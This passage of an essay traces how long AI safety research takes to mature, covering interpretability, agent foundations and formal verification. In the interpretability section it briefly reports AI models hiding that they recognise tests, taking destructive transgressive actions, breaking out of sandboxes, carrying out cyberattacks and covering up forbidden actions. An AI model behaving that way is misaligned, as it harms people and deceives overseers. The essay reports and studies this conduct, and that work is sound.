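The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected that choosing projects this way steers people away from important science. He argued that the biggest discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that it is nearly impossible to predict how they will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to work within ten years. He also feared that a new generation of safety researchers was giving up on understanding intelligence before they knew what they would lose by doing so.

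Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. He said that monitoring a model's written reasoning, or designing safeguards that hold even if the model is misaligned, could decide whether there is a catastrophe. He added that if the outcome is still open, many things should be able to improve it.

Ngo then conceded that engineering might reduce the risk, but only with luck, and he thought it could easily do harm. He wanted more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could confirm before they had to depend on it. By that standard, he considered interpretability and agent foundations almost the only parts of AI safety that were robustly good. Shah thought this confidence was misplaced because any approach could backfire. Another participant pointed out that curiosity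 had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger.

Darwin's example supports Ngo on the timing, because more than twenty years passed between his first notebook on species and *On the Origin of Species*. But Darwin had no deadline, and a ten-year limit does harm only if slower research could finish before transformative AI arrives.

Nanda and colleagues would keep their approach even then, because they believe that long-term progress consists of short steps that researchers can test along the way. The field's history gives this some support. The team's year of improving reconstruction scores went badly because it lacked such tests. On the other hand, the Sonnet 4.5 result began when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. The DeepMind team also allows for curiosity on that scale, which was a matter of weeks, so the result is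 little evidence about discoveries that take decades. The team concedes that some of the field should pursue those.

### What developers rely on in 2026

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on their tests of a model, when they release it. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) that it had "experimented with" interpretability methods as practical tools in its alignment assessment. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools, which translates activations into English. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description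 has to carry information about the activation.

During the audit of Opus 4.6, this method showed that the model often recognised tests without saying so. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the hidden recognition rate exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, though in most of them the model's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a more practical use, in which the tool helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages.

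Training only forces the descriptions to be useful for reconstruction, so they may be false. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic used on its later model Claude Mythos Preview, warns that a similar tool may invent things and says that the company looks for mentions that recur across many activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods.

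The case of the language fault comes close to the third step of maturity, where a decision rests on what a method found. But the fault was visible from outside, and interpretability only explained it. Findings about hidden faults have had less visible consequences. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes destructive actions for its user and that, according to interpretability analyses, it is aware at the time that they are transgressive. Anthropic released the model. For its successor, Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, interpretability was one source of evidence alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thinks the company gathers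 a lot of data and then sets its risk thresholds by feel, usually with good results. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a particular finding changed a release decision.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed course. Its long-term agenda had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text will miss more of it.

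### Amodei's forecasts

In April 2025 Amodei said Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, like an MRI scan. He also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

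Anthropic has not reached the 2027 goal. If "by 2027" means the start of 2027, the company has four weeks left, and meeting even an end-of-2027 deadline looks doubtful. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2's behaviour in real use is harder to predict because the model often suspects it is being tested. That would matter much less if the company had a tool that reliably found most problems. The MRI forecast is for 2030 to 2035, so nobody can score it yet. If it comes true, reliable diagnosis will have taken 16 to 21 years from 2014.

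AI itself has kept much closer to Amodei's schedule than interpretability has, though people can argue about whether it amounts to a country of geniuses. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2, the more restricted version of Mythos 5.2, largely on its own completed a black-hole calculation that physicists had abandoned in 2003 as too laborious. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI makes AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times.

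Amodei also wrote that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by AI in truly real-world situations. Twenty months later, Lindsey listed cases of AI systems carrying out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and trying to cover up forbidden actions. This evidence came years before the earliest date Amodei gave for the MRI.

### Two lead times

| Step of maturity | Partial tools | Full understanding |
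|---|---|---|
| First clear result | 2020, a circuit in an image model | Single behaviours in small models; no complete language model |
| Works on leading AI systems | 2025, the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not reached |
| Developers base decisions on it | 2025–26, in part and alongside other evidence | Not reached |
| Time taken | 11 to 12 years from 2014, or 4 to 5 from 2021 | More than 12 years so far |

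The shorter figure for partial tools starts when Anthropic took up language models, so it leaves out the years in which Olah and others worked out what to look for. A new agenda whose researchers have to find its basic concepts will probably take closer to the longer figure. Both figures are slightly optimistic, since developers still check these tools against other evidence before trusting them.

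Nobody knows how long it will take to fully understand a model, and the minimum grows with each year that passes without success. Gao reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. His next target is a complete explanation of GPT-1, a language model from 2018. A commenter under his post argued that the ambitious approaches could lead somewhere with ten more years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. Ten more years would bring the total to at least 22. Another thought the goal was unattainable, because a model absorbs so much of the world's detail that no person could rule out some hidden structure that overturns the explanation. The work may also take longer than ten years now that teams at two of the largest developers have moved on to nearer goals. If the alignment researcher John Wentworth is right that interpretability needs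 a theory of abstraction, part of the wait also depends on agent foundations research.

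## How long agent foundations has taken

Wentworth's theory of abstraction is part of agent foundations, a research agenda with a clearer starting date than interpretability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Soares works, made agent foundations its main research focus in 2013.

### An agent that builds its successor

One early problem concerned an AI that rewrites itself or builds a replacement. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked when such an agent would approve a successor with the same goals, which would in turn approve another. They called these agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats.

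Agent foundations researchers turned to mathematical proof because small risks add up when an AI rewrites its own code many times. If each of 1,000 rewrites has an independent 0.1% chance of a disastrous error, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A proof adds no new risk at each step if its axioms are true.

But proof creates its own difficulty, which *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017) illustrates with a toy model. Someone asks a program, X, either whether it would like chocolate or whether it accepts another program, Y, as its successor. X can read Y's source code and consult an oracle that reports what follows from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. X wins if it says yes to chocolate and every later program in the chain of successors does too.

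Suppose X says yes to chocolate and accepts Y only if Peano arithmetic proves that Y wins. If the axioms are true, X will never accept a loser. Yet X cannot accept even an exact copy of itself:

1. To accept the copy, X needs a proof that the copy wins.
2. The copy accepts every program that Peano arithmetic proves to be a winner. The proof would therefore have to establish that Peano arithmetic never proves that a chocolate-refusing program wins.
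3. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that one. So the proof would also establish that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
4. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the proof does not exist.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the general difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb that extends Gödel's result. An agent could still approve a successor that used weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

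They found technical ways round the obstacle for agents that reason purely in logic, but had only a crude version for agents that reason with probabilities. They left the case of limited computing power open. They knew that no realistic AI would work like their model, but argued that someone who can't say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is too confused about chess to build a real chess computer.

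In the discussion of the draft, a reader objected that AI had so many possible designs that work on any one would probably prove irrelevant. The reader preferred to wait until the form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) became clearer and then work on making that kind safe. The reply was that even a wrong formal model lets people state exactly what they cannot yet do.

The 2013 model does not describe today's leading systems, which are neural networks that do not choose their actions by proof. But the question it addressed is still relevant, since developers now use their own models to help build the next ones.

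### MIRI from 2013 to 2024

MIRI's researchers also used Löb's theorem, which is behind the obstacle, to prove one of their more surprising results. Two programs play a prisoner's dilemma once, and each can read the other's code. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. They do cooperate, even though it looks as if they would wait for each other forever. Löb's theorem says that if a system proves "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it also proves the statement. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate, and a proof of it would cause both to cooperate, so the condition holds. Later work extended the result to programs that can search only for proofs of limited length.

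The team also worked on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Two of its members, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, wrote *Embedded Agency*, which describes the problems that arise because an agent is part of the world it reasons about.

From 2017 to 2020 MIRI put most of its effort into a different, engineering-heavy line of alignment research. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed". He was not judging agent foundations, which continued on a modest scale. In its mission and strategy update, MIRI (2024) said that it had kept the agent foundations team the same size and had not tried to expand it. MIRI as a whole spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, according to its 2024 fundraising update, so the team's budget was small.

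In its strategy update, published that January, MIRI judged it very unlikely that the alignment field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It made policy and public communication its main work, aiming for an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Most of its researchers had answered a poll the previous autumn, with a median forecast of nine years until AGI.

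MIRI's agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. According to that month's MIRI newsletter, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results in time. The leadership had considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as an independent group, but decided against both.

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the wider change of strategy because she thought MIRI had more to offer in research than in communication in the medium to long term. A commenter under the update also thought MIRI was giving up too early, because perhaps ten to twenty people had ever formed original lines of attack on alignment, and many of them shared the same assumptions. The commenter compared them to physicists in the late 1800s, who spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a wrong assumption,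 until Einstein made rapid progress without it. The commenter thought alignment researchers might similarly solve the problem, or at least become much less confused, within ten years. The commenter also cited Darwin as an example of sudden progress, but Darwin had worked on his theory for many years before he published *On the Origin of Species*.

Some of the delay at MIRI may have been avoidable. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that secret research lacks the feedback public research gets, which he thought slowed the work significantly. Some of his colleagues disagreed. He also lost much of his research time in early 2024 to the decision about the team's future.

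Demski kept working on the successor problem, which he now describes more broadly as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he says he hopes that realistic enough theorems would give practical guidance on building trustworthy systems. In January 2026, he reported on two new papers in *understanding trust project update*. The first treats self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects the agent knows for certain. The second allows that any action might disrupt the agent's own computation. He called this an incremental improvement.

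Demski's main hope is now *Condensation*, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat. He thinks it may help researchers define agency and alignment in terms that still work when an AI changes how it divides the world into concepts. If he is right, part of the 2013 problem could not be solved without a theory that nobody had at the time. Soares argues that serial time limits alignment research because of dependencies like this.

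### Wentworth's plan

In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2021) thought MIRI had been slow because it asked slightly the wrong questions. Its researchers had studied how to design an AI with useful guarantees, so they framed the successor problem in terms of proof systems. Wentworth wanted to understand agents in general, including bacteria, markets and neural networks. Under this approach, an agent that copies itself is a starting model for evolution, and researchers can check the model against living things. He expected the more general theory to be easier to find, because so much data already exists, and more useful whatever form AI took.

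In December 2021 he gave his plan a better than even chance of working in time. His median estimate was that AGI would arrive in 10 to 15 years, between 2031 and 2036. He expected the field to have a workable paradigm within about five years, meaning researchers would know which questions to ask and have tools for answering them. He based the five-year estimate on the rate of progress so far and a gut feeling.

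He most wanted a "thermometer" for abstractions, a tool to extract the concepts a trained network uses and measure them in a standard form. Researchers could then test whether a model has a concept of a tree, or of human values. He hoped to have efficient algorithms ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, so that engineers could apply them to interpretability while he moved on.

### Natural latents

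The main result so far came later and is mathematical. A latent variable is a quantity that explains observations without being one of them. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two parts of a system, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and calls a latent Λ natural if it meets two conditions.

- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.
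- **Mediation.** Once someone knows Λ, one part carries no further information about the other: *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. It meets the redundancy condition because measuring any small region gives nearly the same temperature. It meets the mediation condition because, once the temperature is known, the exact motions of the molecules in one region give almost no information about those in a distant region. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is also redundant, because any small patch of the bicycle's frame shows it. But it probably fails the mediation condition, because the patches also share information about the bicycle's shape.

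The theorem concerns two observers, Alice and Bob, who might be a person and an AI. They make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂ but explain them with different latents. If Alice's latent is natural, she can be sure that Bob's latent determines it, as long as his satisfies mediation. Bob's latent must then account for everything *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common, which includes Alice's latent, because she can work it out from either one alone.

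Without further assumptions about Bob, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be recoverable from his only if it is a natural latent. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, or *X*₂, because each trivially satisfies mediation. To guarantee recovery in both cases, Alice's latent must be recoverable from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Real systems rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also bound the error. They define ε_red, the failure of redundancy, as the uncertainty about Λ that remains after someone sees one part. ε_med similarly measures the failure of mediation. Bob's latent then determines Alice's to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits. In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then does the same again with that coin. Given the second batch, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about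 the majority in the first. Mediation holds exactly (ε_med = 0), so the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

The theorem might eventually help someone confirm that an AI's concept of harm, for example, matches a human one. But the person and the AI must agree in their predictions about the relevant parts of the world, and someone has to find parts that have a natural latent, which many do not. The paper describes its conditions as a first step.

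Some of the surrounding mathematics has had to be redone. Wentworth and Lorell also use a looser definition, in which a part must reveal as much about the latent as the whole system would, but need not determine it. They conjectured that whenever a latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too. After four months of work they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but one step was invalid and they could not repair it. In October 2025 Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that a related theorem was also wrong, and Lorell (2025) published a replacement that uses a different measure of error in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation*. Another attempt to prove the conjecture, described in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, also failed. A new proof of the conjecture came about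 a year after the first.

### The forecast after five years

Wentworth's five years end this month. His 2025 update to *The Plan* describes natural latents as a major foothold, and perhaps the only rigorous one on the core problem so far. He and Lorell were looking for the next foothold and did not know what it would look like. Natural latents help a lot in working out which information matters at a distance, but much less in working out how to represent it or what laws connect the high-level quantities. For a gas, the theory might identify temperature and volume as the right variables without giving the gas law. The other half of the programme, on how training builds the structure of the world into a neural network, was even less developed.

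That falls well short of the paradigm he forecast. He can list the open problems more precisely than in 2021, but he does not have the standard tools that would let a newcomer start solving them. The algorithms he hoped for in early 2022 were late too. At the end of 2023 he had only just solved the theoretical problem of handling approximation. He usually publishes his updates around the end of the year, so he may assess his progress himself within weeks. Nobody can judge his larger forecast, that the plan will work in time, until much nearer AGI.

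Critics in the discussion of the update doubted that the theory was close to completion. One compared it to the hasty generalising Francis Bacon criticised in Aristotle's followers, who jumped from a few examples to a general theory. He thought natural latents lumped together things as different as a particular tree and the concept of a tree, though he had not followed the work closely since mid-2024. Another guessed that some 10,000 people in history had contributed at least as much to the understanding of concepts, and compared looking for the formula for good concepts to looking for one for a strong economy. Both still ranked Wentworth among the best thinkers on alignment.

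They also questioned whether a finished theory would be enough. Wentworth now plans to find a suitable goal among an AI's own concepts and redirect the AI's problem-solving towards it. The second critic argued that values are spread messily through a whole mind. Editing a person might make them work on a mathematics problem for ten minutes, but it could hardly make someone alone on an island work on it for fifty years, because they would keep asking why. Another participant replied that people can easily plan for goals they do not have, which suggests that planning is at least partly separate from goals.

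### What an unfinished theory is worth

MIRI's leaders and Wentworth had fairly similar AGI timelines but made opposite decisions. In 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years, and its leaders concluded that theory would come too late. In 2021, Wentworth estimated 10 to 15 years and wrote that he would change strategy only when AGI was 18 to 24 months away. He expected to make faster progress than MIRI had, and he also put a high value on partial progress.

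He based his rule on how long he would need to turn whatever theory existed into something usable. He estimated less than a year, then added time for testing, a safety margin and a correction for planners' usual optimism. Until only that much time was left, he argued, almost any effort was better spent on reducing confusion, because engineers who don't know what to measure can't tell whether they are making progress.

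The rule only works if someone knows when AGI is two years away. If AGI arrives at Kokotajlo's median for fully automated AI research, Wentworth should switch between the end of this month and the middle of 2027. If it arrives at Ord's median for transformative AI, he could wait until 2036. In a fast takeoff, the signal that AGI is near might come with less than 18 months left, or people might not recognise it.

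The claim that partial understanding is useful is easier to check, because Wentworth named interpretability as the first place where it should help. So far the theory has contributed little there. The main tools in Anthropic's audits were steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and translations of activations into English, and none of them came from work on natural latents. Most of the influence has been from interpretability to the theory. Wentworth and Lorell cite other researchers' findings that different neural networks develop similar internal representations as evidence that concepts converge.

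Wentworth's account of engineering may explain this. He expects most of the work of understanding to go into getting from theory to practice, and applications to become much easier after the first few, as happened with transistors. If so, a theory may have very little practical use until the first application works. If the research stopped today, it would leave some theorems, a better list of questions and people trained to think about them, but no tool an engineer could use.

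People outside the agenda have used its ideas more than its theorems. Giving a personal view in a later forum discussion, a MIRI employee called the agent foundations team a clear success for its time and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The best example may be *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote. It named the threat model in which a system hides its real goals "deceptive alignment", and AI developers now run experiments on this. This influence is real, but the paper's argument did not depend on solving the successor problem or on a theory of abstraction.

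Agent foundations quickly reached the first step on the maturity measure used for interpretability, with the partial solution of 2013, but after 13 years it has not reached the second. This does not show how much of the delay more researchers could have prevented. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten full-time researchers in total work on that topic. With so few people, one would expect slow progress whether the steps must be done in order or the field is just understaffed.

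## How long formal verification has taken

Formal verification is much older than agent foundations or mechanistic interpretability. In 1969, the computer scientist Tony Hoare published rules for proving programs correct. Engineers outside AI already rely on some of the field's results. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives verified compilers and the cryptography in the Linux kernel as examples.

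For most of that time, writing the proofs took the most labour. In 2026 AI systems began to write them in days, though the work had seemed to need years of expert effort. This is evidence against the premise that a late start cannot be made up. How strong that evidence is depends on what a verified claim needs besides a proof.

### A water tank with a proof

Suppose a farmer wants to be certain that a 100-litre water tank will never overflow. A controller checks the level once a minute and opens or closes the inlet valve. A verified claim about the tank has three parts.

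- **The model** describes how the system behaves. If the level is *x* litres now, then a minute later it is *x*′ = max(0, *x* + *u* − *d*), where *u* is the water that comes in and *d* ≥ 0 is the water the farmer draws off. Below 90 litres the valve is open and *u* is at most 8. At 90 litres or more the valve is closed and *u* = 0. The level starts at 98 litres or less.
- **The specification** states what must be true: *x* ≤ 100 at every check.
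- **The proof** connects the two. Suppose the level is at most 98 now. If it is below 90, no more than 8 litres come in, so it stays below 98. If it is 90 or more, nothing comes in, so it cannot rise. Either way it is still at most 98 a minute later, and the same reasoning applies to every minute after that.

The proof covers every possible pattern of water use, which testing cannot do. But the real tank can still overflow if the valve sticks or rain gets in, because the model leaves both out. The specification is also flawed, because a controller that never opens the valve would satisfy it while leaving the farmer without water.

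Proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq, are programs that check proofs like this one step by step. In Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel does the checking. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written its kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. But a kernel cannot check whether the valve sticks. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, point out that a checker cannot establish whether the model matches the real system or whether the specification states what people want.

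In 2024 *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposed using the same three parts to make advanced AI safe: a world model that describes how an AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. The tank needs a model with only one changing quantity, while an AI that runs a power grid would need one that covers equipment, weather and millions of customers.

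### Twenty person-years for a small kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, the core of an operating system. This core controls what other programs may do with the computer's memory and hardware. Its proof shows that the code does exactly what the specification requires for every input. seL4 has only about 8,700 lines of code, but according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

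Gerwin Klein and colleagues published the seL4 proof in 2009, forty years after Hoare's paper. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran those tests about a decade ago.

Few companies followed because verification takes so much work. At seL4's rate of effort per line, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years, and Ammann notes that proof effort has scaled poorly as systems grow. Formal verification of software reached real use decades ago, but only where someone could pay for the work.

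### The proofs of 2026

Kleppmann's *Prediction* (December 2025) argued that AI would change this because language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs. It doesn't matter if a model hallucinates, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. Earlier, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* had found that Anthropic's Claude could complete many difficult steps alone, but needed an expert as "project manager" for the whole proof.

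The largest proofs of the following year were in mathematics.

| Proof | Agents | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September | Dozens | 11 days | 13 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, repeated in November | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 2 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups, October | Dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million |

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude translated a simplified version of Wiles's argument into Lean, which requires every step to be written out, including those a human reader would fill in. Mathematicians had begun the same job in 2024 and expected it to take years.

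People gave the agents little direction during those 11 days. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, occasionally told them which part to do first. But people had contributed a good deal before the successful run began. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform Peng and others had designed, which records how the statements depend on each other.

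The November repeat, described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), used a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers. The team organised itself through a shared database, without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. It had an easier start than the first team because the researchers supplied 60 statements to prove, the definitions used in those statements and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof.

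The hardest of the 60 was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of completion. A Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), reports that about 750 helpers split it into 2,418 subtasks. The subtasks were nested at most ten levels deep.

That shape explains much of the speed. If two thousand steps had to be done one after another, most of the 750 agents would have been waiting. In Lean, an agent can also use a lemma as soon as another agent has stated it, before anyone has proved it. Formal proof is therefore close to the parallel extreme in Soares's model, at least once someone knows how the argument goes. Working out the argument can be slow, as it was for Wiles, who needed a year just to repair a gap in his first version.

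Formalizing the classification of finite simple groups took more human direction. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. Some 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents throughout. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and show the blueprint they gave the agents at the start. If all 31 had worked on all 24 days, the total would be 744 person-days, or roughly three working years, not counting preparation.

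The project also found a flaw in one of the published arguments and had to work around it. *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the flaw was almost 40 years old.

In November Axiom went on to translate the Stacks Project, an approximately 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the agents found many of their own tasks, although one of the company's Lean experts had first taught them what good work looks like.

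### Proofs about real software

A project closer to AI safety appeared on 22 October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Programmers use such libraries as ready-made parts for tasks like opening images or unpacking files. All 123 came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

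OSS-Fuzz runs fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. A fuzz test can try a billion inputs and still miss one that causes a crash. Claude turned the existing tests into specifications and then proved that the code would not fail on any input that met the stated conditions. Rocq checked the proofs. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, this work covered 239 entry points.

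The proofs apply to the compiled machine code, so they do not depend on the compiler having translated the program correctly. They also revealed bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired some of the faulty code and proved the repaired version correct.

These results are narrower than the one for seL4. They cover programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor, in a simplified model of Linux and with inputs up to a set size. They also prove much less about each program, since a library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer. seL4's proof rules out any departure from its specification. Verification does take less effort than it used to, but dividing 20 person-years by the time Claude took doesn't show how much less.

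The specifications were also unusually easy to obtain. Engineers had already written the fuzz tests, and almost everyone agrees that a program should not corrupt its own memory. The proofs needed little human direction partly because people had already made the important decisions.

### Who writes the specification?

The specification of Fermat's Last Theorem is one line long, and nobody disputes its wording. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that Claude had proved the same statement that appears in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Most software has no agreed statement to check a proof against, and neither does "safe behaviour" by an AI.

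Tolmach and Klaus give a small example in which researchers gave an AI formaliser the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The formaliser rewrote the claim with *x* as a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim now had a valid proof. The researchers found silent changes of this kind in every specially trained formaliser they tested.

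Formal models of real software can also be wrong. When another team asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping computers in agreement, it more or less reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper. This specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

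In a study summarised by ScienceToStartup, however, Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark called CLEVER, and 81.3% also passed a stricter automatic comparison. CLEVER consists of short programming exercises that come with a description of what the program should do. The two findings are compatible because Claude can often formalise an intention that someone has already put into words, but does less well when it has to work out what a large system does.

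AI will probably continue to improve at both. astrangeattractor, in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, expects it to make specifications cheaper to write as well as proofs, though it may not help much with organisations that are slow to adopt verified code. The harder part is deciding what the specification should require. Ammann's programme, for example, wants to be able to put an upper limit on the chance of harm compared with doing nothing. One way to write this is

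*P*(harm | the AI acts) ≤ *P*(harm | nobody acts) + ε.

To use the formula, someone must define harm, choose ε and estimate the probabilities. A patient, a hospital and an insurer might each choose a different ε, and no proof assistant can determine which is right. Ammann treats this as a problem for social scientists as well as mathematicians, and asks how the people affected could help choose.

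The estimates need a world model, and building one can take a lot of human time. HASH, a British start-up that studied how verified AI could manage the supply of medicines, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry for its modelling work. An AI can interview people faster, but it would still have to wait for a drug shortage to see how suppliers react.

Critics of verification usually make this point. Metz observes in *Cyber Defence* that software is much messier than mathematics and that designers cannot foresee everything its users will do. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but does not feel confident when he hears that a system has been verified, because verified systems still have bugs and people mean many different things by "verified". The objection is stronger for an AI that acts in society than for a file decompressor, because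 a proof would need an accurate model of how voters or markets respond to the AI's advice, and nobody has one.

A defender can reply that a useful model need not be accurate in every detail. The model of the tank allows for any amount of water use by the farmer instead of predicting it. Ammann wants models that similarly leave some probabilities open, along with monitors that raise an alarm when events stop fitting the model. A sensor could detect the water level rising when the valve was supposed to be closed. This works well if a safe fallback exists, such as a second valve. But a model that allows for everything an AI's advice might cause could rule out nearly every useful action, and some harms would be under way before a monitor detected them.

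By the steps of maturity, formal verification has reached routine use for some ordinary software, but the goal of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is still at an early stage. Proofs about the code around an AI may be useful within a year or two. Proving that a leading AI system will not cause serious harm in the wider world would need specifications and models that do not exist.

### ARIA's bet on Safeguarded AI

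Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to this ambition before AI could write large proofs. Its Safeguarded AI programme has run since mid-2024, at first under Dalrymple, and is due to end in late 2027. The original aim was to show that leading AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks its outputs against a specification.

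The plan had three technical areas: developing the mathematical languages and tools, training AI to use them, and testing the results in fields such as energy networks and clinical trials. The archived funding calls on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page show that the agency meant to give £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to a single non-profit for the machine-learning work. It would first pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

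ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area in November 2025, shortly before applications for the main award closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general AI would soon have many of the abilities the non-profit was supposed to develop, and that he would more likely than not have rejected all the applicants. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who suggested stopping at once.

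A few months later, ARIA dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved the applications area's focus to cybersecurity. ARIA said on the programme page for *Safeguarded AI* that it did so because rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that risky, dual-use AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people much less if anyone can use a powerful model without it. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely.

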